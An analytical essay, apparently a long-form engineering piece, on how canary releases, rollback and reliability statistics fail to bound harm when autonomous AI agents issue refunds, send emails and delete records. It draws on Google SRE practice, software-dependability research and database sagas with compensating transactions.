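# Where progressive delivery assumptions break when AI agents are given more autonomy

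## How progressive delivery works and the four things it assumes

Progressive delivery means releasing software in stages. A team gives a change to a small share of its users, compares how the software behaves for them and for everyone else, and then either gives the change to more people or returns to the old version. Companies that run large internet services routinely work this way, and some teams that build AI agents have adopted the practice.

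James Governor, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, came up with the name after a conversation with Sam Guckenheimer, who ran a product at Microsoft, as Governor recounts in *Towards Progressive Delivery* (2018). Guckenheimer talked about the "blast radius" of a change, meaning how many users it would affect and in what ways. Microsoft kept that radius small at first, for instance by releasing to its own staff in one region, and widened it until everyone had the new version. Guckenheimer called this "progressive experimentation". Governor changed the noun and applied the new term to existing engineering practices, including canary releases, A/B tests and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for chosen users). In *Progressive Delivery*, Governor, Harrison and colleagues (2025) extended the term to include giving users a say in when they take a change. *Governed Capability Evolution*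 (2026) describes a narrower operational core, which consists of choosing an audience, making each increase depend on measurements, and rolling back automatically.

The alternative is to release to everyone at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file this way and crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion.

### One release, step by step

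Suppose an online shop has a new version of the service that shows product prices. A rollout tool installs the new version on a few machines and sends them 5% of requests. These machines are the canary, and the rest, which still run the old version, are the control. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation.

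Engineers then compare a few measurements for the two groups. Google prefers measurements that track what users notice, such as the share of requests that fail and the time a response takes, and advises against using more than about a dozen. Engineers also need separate figures for each version, because a small canary's errors barely show on a graph of the whole service.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated system at Google that compares data on the canary and control groups and returns PASS or FAIL. It runs checks such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and one failed check fails the release. It needs at least five minutes of data. After a PASS, the rollout tool can widen the release; after a FAIL, it can pause the release, reverse it or call an engineer. The designers built the system to answer the relative question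 "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" and deliberately left out any judgment of whether the service is healthy in absolute terms.

The time a release spends at one stage is its observation window. For applications built on language models, such as chatbots, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. When the window ends, the release goes to more people. A typical sequence is the team itself, then 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Some teams expand by location. Governor quotes an IBM engineer who could have updated 1,500 deployments within a minute but chose to start with Sydney.

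If the canary does badly, the team returns to the previous version, which is called rollback. Where a company keeps two complete copies of a system, Google describes rollback as a trivial reversal of a router change. A team that can't roll back has to roll forward, which means finding the defect, fixing it and shipping the fix while the defect still affects users. Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, told Governor and colleagues that rolling back aggressively was the feature that made gradual release worth having.

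Progressive delivery seems to work for ordinary software. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's automated system judged hundreds of thousands of changes a day and had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that did not use it had noticeably more of them. The comparison is loose because groups chose whether to use the system, and Davidovič and Beyer concede that they struggled to measure its effect. Still, Google probably would not maintain a system of that size unless it was useful.

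### Why a small release does little harm

The case for the canary rests on a piece of arithmetic. Google takes a defective release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If everyone gets it, 20% of all requests fail. If the canary gets 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. The number of failures before the team reverses the release is

$$F = R \times T \times s \times p$$

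where *R* is the number of requests per hour, *T* the hours until rollback, *s* the share of traffic that reaches the new version and *p* the chance that the new version fails a request. With 100,000 requests an hour and half an hour to notice and react, a full release produces 10,000 failures and a 5% canary produces 500. Harm is proportional to exposure, so a team can buy as much safety as it likes by shrinking *s*.

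Google calls this a very simple model with clear flaws. It treats load as uniform. It assumes a team can use its whole error budget, the amount of failure a service can have and still meet its reliability target, on canaries. It also takes *T* to be about the same for a small release and a full one, although a fault can take longer to show in 5% of traffic, with the delay depending on sample size. The most important limit, given in a footnote, is that the analysis covers only availability, meaning whether the service responds, and excludes incidents such as a data leak.

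That exclusion is reasonable for a service that shows prices, where a failed request delays one customer for a few seconds until they reload the page. The harm from a leak can't be counted per request. If the canary version exposes the customer database, the whole database is leaked, and the 5% in the formula gives no protection.

### Releasing an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues built such agents for the Brazilian bank Nubank. Their paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), distinguishes agents from workflows by who controls the order of the steps. The developer fixes a workflow's steps in advance, while an agent's model decides what to do next after each result.

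A customer-service agent at the same online shop can read orders, send email, issue refunds and delete records. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery data, decides that the parcel is lost, refunds the price and emails a confirmation. Another customer asks to close her account, and the agent deletes it. The full sequence of steps the agent takes on one task is called a trajectory. The refund, the email and the deletion are side effects, which are changes the agent makes outside its own software.

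A release of this agent also includes more than code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a team has to version and control. The model belongs on that list too. When Gupta and colleagues moved their card-delivery agent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer information before it replied, until they added an instruction to do so. GPT-4.1 had inferred this step from context.

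Permissions are the tools, data and systems that an agent may use without asking a person. The shop can expand its rollout by letting the agent serve 1%, then 10%, then all customers. It can also expand the agent's permissions, letting it read orders, then send email, then issue refunds, then delete records. Either change increases exposure, which is how much the release can affect. A team can make one change without the other.

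Writers on agent governance have divided the permissions axis more finely. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates agency, what a system can perceive and affect, from autonomy, how much it does without human involvement, and gives each five levels. Agency runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access, to writes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes nearly the same split under other names. An agent with refund powers that waits for a clerk's approval each time has high agency and little autonomy. Both properties matter for a rollout because what the agent can do when nobody is checking depends on both.

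A canary defined by traffic varies only the share of users. It doesn't limit the damage one failure does, which the formula above omits. With a term *c* for that damage, expected harm is *R* × *T* × *s* × *p* × *c*. For a price page, *c* is small and nearly constant, but for the agent it depends on permissions. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and gives the agent 5% of them, and the agent goes badly wrong in one in 500 conversations. That is one bad conversation a day. If the agent can only read orders, one customer gets a wrong answer. If it can delete records, and the deletion it requests happens to match every order from last March, the same 5% traffic share leads to damage for thousands of people who never spoke to the agent.

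Guckenheimer's "blast radius" covered both how many users a change affects and how it affects them, but the percentages that engineers now quote measure only the number of users. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that a team can also limit a canary by classes of tools, number of tool calls, permitted data, running time and budget. Lonkar advises that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes, while an agent that modifies records may need to run in shadow, without live effect, or behind human approval. The paper is theoretical and does not test the scheme on a real agent.

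In real rollouts the axes often move together. Gupta and colleagues launched each variant of the card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and then raised the share. The first variant could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person; later ones could look up deliveries and, eventually, reissue a card. So each new power sensibly started with a small audience, but within each release they describe changing only the audience. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes the same pattern in a conversational assistant, which went from replayed traffic with no live users to a low-traffic canary and then expanded by region and language.

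### The four assumptions

Anyone who relies on a traffic-based canary takes four things for granted about how the released software fails. Price pages mostly satisfy them.

**Failures are quickly observable.** A failure has to change something the team measures, within the observation window, by enough to separate the canary from the control. A harm that no metric registers counts as a PASS. *T* in the formula also depends on quick detection, because it runs from when the harm starts, whether or not anyone has noticed. Google points out that a canary must last at least as long as one unit of work, which takes seconds for a web request. An agent's unit of work may be a long trajectory, and its consequences can take even longer to appear. Gupta and colleagues tracked customer satisfaction, collected right after each conversation, along with the share of problems solved without a person, the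 rate of handovers to human staff and the error rate. A card sent to the wrong address would probably count as a success on all four metrics until the customer noticed it hadn't arrived. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, proposes better triggers for agents, including alerts for leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls, but these also detect only problems that somebody thought to look for.

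**Failures are independent across users.** This assumption means that a failure in the canary hurts only the canary's users, and that failures arrive separately at some steady rate instead of all together. Harm is proportional to exposure only if both are true. The comparison with the control group also depends on the first, since a control group that the canary has damaged is no longer a baseline. Google admits that isolation is imperfect even for web services, because the two groups share databases and networks, and a response from the canary can change what the same client next sends to the control. If both groups get worse together, a relative test detects no difference, so Google's engineers recommend checking absolute targets as well. The assumption is weaker still for the shop's agent, which writes to records that every customer depends on. All its copies run the same model with the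 same instructions, so a message that misleads one copy may mislead the others on the same afternoon.

**Rollback undoes the failure.** Returning to the old version has to stop new harm and leave no serious harm behind. Google's formula accounts only for stopping new harm. It counts failures until *T* and assumes that those failures are minor enough to ignore. For the shop's agent, rollback replaces the model or the prompt, but the refunds stay paid. Lonkar notes that restoring a configuration does not reverse external side effects. A team may be able to offset some of them with a compensating action, such as charging the customer again. Others can't be undone, such as an email that disclosed someone's address. Safin and Balta add that reversibility depends on the action and the tool, so a clerk's approval does not make a deletion any more reversible. Google came close to this problem when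 it warned that artificial test traffic on a billing system could start charging real customers. Rollback also fails for ordinary software more often than the router example suggests, mostly because of stored data.

**Behavior is the same at small and large exposure.** The failure rate in the canary has to predict the rate after the release widens. Otherwise, passing one stage gives no reason to move to the next. Google advises making the canary representative by running it on enough traffic, for long enough, and during busy hours, because performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. Using several stages helps because each sample is closer to the whole. Representative sampling is harder for models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that when the incoming data drift over time, the comparison window drifts with them, and that this case has had little formal treatment.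 When a release gives an agent new permissions, there may be no sample at all of how it will use them. A month of flawless order lookups is very weak evidence of how an agent will use permission to delete, because it has had no chance to misuse that permission. An agent may also change during the canary, for instance by adding to its own memory, which is why Lonkar would forbid a candidate version to modify itself while engineers are evaluating it.

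These assumptions can fail separately. A wrong refund may be obvious immediately and affect only one customer, yet the money may be hard to recover. A leaked password may go unnoticed for months and be impossible to take back. IMDA advises organizations to roll agents out gradually and monitor them continuously, and it lists reversibility among the factors that determine risk. This advice is sound, but how much safety a gradual rollout adds depends on which assumption fails.

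### What the evidence can establish

Probability theory gives the number of conversations a team must watch before a rare error is likely to appear, and an analysis of actions can separate the reversible ones from the irreversible ones. Neither shows how often real agents make such errors or take irreversible actions. Outage records from ordinary software provide a baseline, because they show where rollback already fails without agents.

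Incident reports show that agents can cause a given kind of damage, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens because people write up disasters and don't count uneventful runs. Companies' accounts of their own limited deployments come closest to a direct test of progressive delivery, although the companies decide what to disclose. Controlled experiments are better for identifying causes, because researchers can change the agent's permissions, the length of the task or the presence of an attacker, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the agent behaves differently. However, the setting is artificial, and some models may recognize it as a test. Usage data cover ordinary work on a larger scale than any experiment and show how much people let agents do unsupervised, but they don't capture most harm. Trials of alternatives to the traffic-based canary, such as software that can undo an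 agent's actions, can show that a safeguard works on the tasks its builders chose.

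## How much a small rollout can detect: rare, delayed and correlated failures

Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and holds its agent at 5% of traffic for two days. The canary handles 1,000 conversations in that time, and the engineers find nothing wrong. This result falls well short of showing that the agent is safe, and it is even weaker evidence if failures take time to surface or tend to happen together.

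### Rare failures

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails in any one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the clean run leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a canary of n conversations has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.3%, which would mean 30 failures a day once the shop's agent serves everyone, or 3,000 a day for a company with a million daily conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the canary can't show that. The agent in the earlier example went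 badly wrong in one conversation in 500, and a canary of 1,000 would contain no such failure about one time in seven.

The cost of a tighter bound rises quickly. At 500 canary conversations a day, the shop would need:

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean conversations needed | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | less than 1 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 600 |

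*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations. If 150 in a row contain no new kind of decision, then with 95% confidence fewer than 2% of future ones will. The rule assumes that the team fixes the number of conversations in advance, so the 95% is only approximate for a team that checks after each one. The count also starts again whenever the mix of tasks changes, which is awkward for progressive delivery because a new stage often brings in a new region or type of customer.

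*READY or Not* (2026) uses 375 held-out cases to qualify agents for business use. It computes an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate for cases the agent handles alone, then adds an assumed success rate for cases sent to human reviewers, without accounting for uncertainty in that assumption. Even if the agent succeeded on all 375 cases, a failure rate of 0.8% would still be plausible.

A clean canary is still useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no observed harms should shift the odds from a given harm rate toward one half as large. With 520 test prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 if the higher rate is 1%, but only by about 1.3 if it is 0.1%. Kaur finds that at the 1% level, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. A canary is therefore good at catching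 common failures, which is mostly what engineers have used it for.

Automated canary analysis also has a problem with rare failures. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's relative comparisons work extremely poorly on a metric that is normally zero, though this had little practical effect at Google, where engineers had simple workarounds. But the number of wrongful deletions by an agent should normally be zero, so a team should stop the release after the first one, without waiting for a significant difference from the control.

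The count also depends on what a team calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by its expected number of queries, and repeats the forecast under three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful output, the second adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the third also adds gibberish. Answers that should have been refusals made up 14% of the output of Gemma, one of the tested models. The shop would have to decide, for example, whether an unnecessary but honest refund counts as a failure.

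### Delayed failures

A refund sent to the wrong account may go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the delay before anyone notices a failure is exponential, meaning that the chance of discovery is the same every day, with an average of 14 days. The share of failures that surface within *t* days is then

$$1 - e^{-t/14}$$

which for a two-day observation window is 13%. Even this is generous, because it treats every failure as if it had happened in the first minute. If conversations arrive evenly over the two days, the average failure has had only one day to surface, and the share falls to about 7%.

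This weakens the rule of three considerably. If the team can see only about 7% of failures, 1,000 conversations count as about 68, and a clean window rules out only failure rates above 4.4%. If the agent actually fails in 1% of conversations, the canary harms ten customers on average, but fewer than one of those failures on average surfaces in time, and about half of such canaries end without a complaint.

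The shop would have to wait 42 days after the last conversation to see 95% of the failures. Google notes that a team releasing daily can't run a canary for a week, and it strongly advises against running several canaries at once because they contaminate each other's signals.

Google's rule that a canary must last at least one unit of work sets a minimum duration in any case. Suppose the shop's agent handles lost-parcel claims that take five days because it has to wait for the carrier's reply. A two-day window closes before any claim has finished. Only short tasks finish in that time, so a dashboard of completed tasks can show good results while every difficult case is still open. Five days is only the minimum, because a claim that starts on the last day needs five more, and a wrong decision on it needs further time to surface.

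A better design would admit two days' worth of claims, then stop intake and follow those claims to the end before the shop decides. For multistage jobs, Google recommends keeping each unit of work with either the canary or the control throughout. This complicates rollback for an agent, because the team has to either let the suspect version finish its open claims or hand them over half done.

The shop can also look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. A clerk could check every refund in the canary against the order on the same day, which is feasible for 1,000 conversations but probably not for 10,000 a day. The clerk would then find any recognizable mistake within hours. Kaur similarly argues that when a benchmark has a fixed number of trials, more sensitive detection is the only way to catch a rare harm. I think the best argument for a small first stage is that people can inspect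 all of it.

### Correlated failures

The bounds so far assume that conversations are independent tests, but often they are not. If a carrier's warehouse floods and twenty customers ask about their parcels, those twenty conversations test the agent on one situation.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose the data come in clusters of *m* runs, and let ρ be the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Averaging *m* independent runs divides the variance by *m*. Correlation multiplies the result by

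$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 1,000 conversations in 50 clusters of 20, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the canary carries the information of about 95 conversations. The bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 3%. This is a rough figure, because the design effect describes the precision of an average, and the bound after zero failures also depends on how the failures bunch. With ρ = 1 the shop would have 50 observations and a bound of 6%.

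Using a single model for every customer raises ρ. If one copy of the agent takes "held at depot" in the carrier's notice to mean "lost", the others probably will too, whereas twenty human clerks would misread the notice in different ways, and some would ask a colleague. Random variation in the model's output lowers ρ somewhat, but it doesn't remove a shared misunderstanding.

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that even separately built systems fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reviews an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, given in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*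 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are hard. When one version fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard and that the next version will fail on it too.

The same reasoning applies if the shop adds a second model to check refunds. Suppose the agent errs once in 100 refunds and the checker misses one error in 100. If the two failed independently, one refund in 10,000 would be wrong and get past the checker. If the checker misses half of the errors the agent actually makes, because both tend to fail on the same cases, one refund in 200 would.

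Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the agent fails only when a carrier changes the format of its tracking data, which happens about once a month. A two-day canary has a 6% chance of including such a day, however many conversations it handles. Under the assumptions above, the shop would learn more from 200 conversations about unrelated problems than from the 1,000 clustered ones. Agents that exchange messages can have correlated failures too, because one agent may pass its mistake to another as an instruction.

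### When one event costs more than the canary was meant to risk

Harm is proportional to exposure when a release produces many small failures. Suppose the shop plans to risk $5,000 on its two-day canary, mostly in mistaken refunds, but the agent also has permission to delete records. One badly specified deletion could wipe the whole order history and cost, say, $2 million.

This loss can happen only once. If the chance of it is *q* per conversation, the expected loss over *n* conversations is

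$$L\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)$$

where *L* is the $2 million. With *q* at one in 1,000, the canary has a 63% chance of losing the records. A full release would handle 20,000 conversations in the same two days and almost certainly lose them. So the canary has 5% of the traffic and 63% of the expected harm.

If *q* is one in 100,000, the expected loss is again nearly proportional to traffic, at about $20,000 for the canary and $360,000 for the full release. The canary's expected loss is four times what the shop meant to risk, and it is an average, since about 99 canaries in 100 will lose nothing and one will lose $2 million. To keep the expected loss from this event below $5,000, *q* would have to be under one in 400,000. By the rule of three, the shop would need 1.2 million conversations without the event to show that, before it could justify a canary of 1,000.

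Princeton researchers who test agents found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. They also warn that infrequent, severe failures can be a reason not to deploy. The shop can budget for the refunds, but it needs assurance about the rare severe failures from something other than the canary.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

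Engineers who certify aircraft faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10 billion hours on average. A laboratory running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

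Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures should lead an observer to expect. They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate, and they represented an observer who knows nothing about that rate in advance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after any clean period, there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will be clean. The same rule works if we count conversations instead of hours. After 1,000 clean conversations, the shop has an even chance of another 1,000, but its chance of handling 20,000 more without a failure, which is two days at full traffic, is just under 5%. Often that doesn't matter, because the shop can tolerate a few wrong refunds, but it matters a great deal if a failure means losing the order history.

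Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini reported test data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as engineers fixed faults, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterward. Changing an agent's prompt can also introduce new faults, so the evidence a team collected before the change is no longer enough.

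Butler and Finelli allowed one possible exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their 114 years of testing would become 16 days on a single copy. An agent is closer to this exception than a flight controller, because a team can run many simulated customers in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, but argued that the doubt is then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the automatic judge of the answers is reliable. Both doubts are serious for an agent, since simulated customers may not behave like real ones and the judge is often another language model.

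### Prior knowledge, stress tests and conservative estimates

A record of safe releases gives the shop some evidence about its agent's next version, but nowhere near the assurance needed for the deletion. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the shop has released ten earlier versions without a disaster, that probability is 92%. The estimate assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity between software products. When Gupta and colleagues changed only the model, their card-delivery agent lost a basic step.

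Another reply is stress testing, as when engineers load a bridge beyond any normal weight and infer that it will hold under ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inference was mostly unavailable for software, because specific combinations of events cause failures and there is often no quantity like weight to increase. Kaur is more hopeful about tests designed to provoke harm. If a test elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. Those percentages are illustrative, and the argument depends on them. A test that elicits harm equally often from safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. A team would need examples of both kinds of agent to measure these rates, and even then a model that recognizes the test could make the result misleading.

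Conservative Bayesian methods try to use prior knowledge without overstating it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that experts can rarely be certain of their claims about reliability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, the method then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

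Suppose the shop is 80% confident, on good grounds, that its agent fails in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, and it wants to be confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 80% of the probability at one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean conversations, the shop's confidence rises to 91%. It reaches 95% after about 1,750, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If both rates were 100 times smaller, as the deletion would require, 1,000 clean conversations would raise the shop's confidence only from 80% to 80.1%. Nearly all of the assurance would then come from the prior, so the shop should examine how it arrived at the 80%.

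*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing record of clean runs can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if the assessor doubts that the runs are independent. This is presumably because a very long clean record starts to look like one test repeated many times. The effect disappears if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hard to believe of a language model.

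Staged release can build on these methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal for self-driving cars in which safe operation at one stage supports a conservative prediction about a limited period ahead, and that prediction determines how far deployment may grow. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation that could serve this purpose. Without prior knowledge, the permitted growth is tiny. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 conversations without a failure justify 95% confidence only that the next 53 will also be failure-free, while the usual rollout from 1% to 10% to everyone multiplies traffic by about ten at each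 step.

How much these limits matter depends on the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit. They had meant that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim and the level of confidence, and that people should check whether that evidence is feasible to gather.

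If the shop can't show that the agent fails rarely enough, it can change the system so that it doesn't depend on a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to provide separate protection. The shop can similarly remove the agent's permission to delete in bulk, which limits the loss whatever the failure rate.

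## Which actions can be undone: transactions, compensation and irrevocable effects

Rolling back the shop's agent does not undo the refunds it has paid or the emails it has sent. Long before AI customer-service agents existed, database researchers studied which effects a computer system can undo, and most of their findings apply to these agents.

### Protected and real actions

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one unit. If the shop moves $60 from one account to another, the database either changes both balances or leaves both alone. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction by whether the system needs to undo them, and whether it can, if the transaction fails. The system doesn't need to undo unprotected actions, such as work on a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as changes to a database record. Nobody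 can undo real actions once they have happened, and Gray's examples of these include operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Protected actions can be undone because the system logs the old and new values whenever it changes a record. To undo a transaction, it works back through the log and restores the old values. Restoring them doesn't reverse any effects the transaction had outside the system's records.

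Gray's remedy for real actions was to delay them until the transaction has committed, after which the system will no longer reverse it. Until then, the system only records what it intends to do. A cash machine that follows this rule commits the debit before it pays out the money.

Once a transaction has committed, the only way to correct it is to run another one, called a compensating action. If an employer underpays someone, it pays the difference. Accountants have long corrected errors by adding a new entry, never by altering the books. In The Register's interview *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray put the boundary between reversible and irreversible effects at the edge of the computer system. A hole drilled in a piece of metal, for example, can't be undone. For the shop's agent, the edge is roughly the shop's own database, and the agent couldn't do much for customers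 without reaching past it.

### Output that a system can't take back

Crash recovery has the same limit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes programs that regularly save their state to reliable storage so they can restart from the last saved state, or checkpoint, after a crash. This goes wrong if the program sent something out after the checkpoint. The restarted program has no record of sending it, and some outputs can't be taken back, such as the bills a cash machine has dispensed. So before a system releases any output, it has to make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Computer scientists call this the output-commit problem.

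Suppose the shop's agent refunds $60 and crashes before it saves that fact. After the restart it may refund the $60 again. Gray's solution was to number each action so that the receiving system discards duplicates. That works if the restarted agent makes the same decision. But a language model may decide the second time to send a replacement, which has its own number, and the customer ends up with both. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that a system can recover its earlier state by replay only if it has logged every nondeterministic event, meaning anything that its starting state doesn't determine. For an agent, that includes the model's replies. A team that saves each reply before the agent acts on it can restart the agent without contradicting what customers have already seen.

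None of this helps if the agent's decision was wrong. The survey covers only programs that fail by stopping, not those that keep running and do the wrong thing. Replay reproduces bad decisions as faithfully as good ones, but engineers who roll back a faulty version want to discard its decisions. They could hold back all output until they trust the version, but customers would then wait for their refunds throughout the observation window, or for weeks if mistakes take that long to appear. The agent also needs to send some output before it can continue, such as when it asks a customer for a photo of a damaged parcel.

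If a program rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to roll back too, and so does any program that heard from that one. In the worst case, every program returns to its starting point and all the work is lost. But a bank or a parcel carrier will not roll back its systems just because the shop did.

### Sagas

Gray saw this difficulty in the work of a travel agent. The agent books a flight, a car and a hotel, and each booking is a finished transaction with a separate company. If the traveler cancels, the agent has to cancel each booking with the company concerned. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a sequence of transactions that commit one by one, each with its own compensating action. If the steps are *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, their compensating actions are *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, and step *k* fails, the system ends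 up running

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_{k-1},\ C_{k-1},\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

Step *k* needs no compensation, because it is a transaction in its own right and leaves nothing behind when it fails. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes how to run such a sequence in practice. With a coordinating program in charge, it goes roughly like this:

1. The coordinator runs a step, which commits in its own system.
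2. It saves a record of the step together with the action that would compensate for it, including details such as the payment number.
3. If a step fails, the coordinator tries again, since many failures are temporary.
4. If the retries fail too, it reads the saved records and runs the compensating actions, usually starting with the latest.
5. If a compensating action fails, the coordinator resumes from that point and tries it again.
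6. If that keeps failing, it alerts a person and passes on the reason for the failure.

A crash between the first two points would leave a refund that the coordinator doesn't know about, so a careful design also records each step before starting it. Repeating a compensating action must also have the same effect as doing it once. Otherwise, retries over a slow network could make the shop charge a customer three times for one mistaken refund.

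It matters for an agent that a compensating action can itself fail. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) requires that a compensation, once begun, must finish, because aborting it makes no sense. Outside the database, nobody can guarantee that. *Compensating Action*, in Enterprise Integration Patterns, gives the example of a bank that credits the wrong account. Reversing the credit can fail if the owner has withdrawn the money, and the bank may have to send the debt to collections or write it off. An engineer interviewed for *Compensations in Workflows* described failed compensations that need compensations of their own, until someone has to fix an error in a database column by hand. Gray wrote in 1981 that, if all else fails, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

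Some steps have no compensating action. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. After the pivot, the system can no longer back out and has to finish using steps that it can safely repeat until they succeed. The usual advice is to leave the step that is hardest to reverse until last, after every check has passed. Programmers can follow this advice in an ordinary saga because they choose the order of the steps, but an agent's model chooses the order as it goes and may email a customer about a refund before trying to issue it. Even if a team attaches a compensating action to each tool, it can't know in advance where the pivot will fall unless it also restricts the order in which the agent may call the tools.

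### One refund, rolled back

On Monday a customer writes that her $60 lamp hasn't arrived. The new version of the agent reads the order and misreads the carrier's status, "held at depot", as "lost". It refunds the $60 to her card, emails her that the lamp is lost, and deletes the order record because it classifies the case as closed. The lamp arrives on Tuesday. On Thursday the engineers discover the error and roll back the version.

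A saga coordinator would have recorded this as a success, since every step worked. Korth and colleagues describe such transactions as committed erroneously, meaning that the system detected no error and people later learned from outside facts that the decision was a mistake. Nothing triggers the compensation automatically, so someone at the shop has to start it.

Rollback stops new mistakes of this kind but restores nothing for this customer. The rest depends on what the shop does next:

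| Step | Possible compensating action | Cost | What the shop can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | None needed, apart from deleting copies in the agent's memory | Very little | Nothing, unless a copy left the shop |
| Refund $60 | Ask the customer to repay, or charge her again | Staff time, perhaps fees and a dispute | The money, if she can't or won't repay |
| Email her | Send a correction | A second message and some goodwill | Whatever she did because she believed the first one |
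| Delete the record | Copy it back from a backup | An engineer's time | Changes since the last backup |

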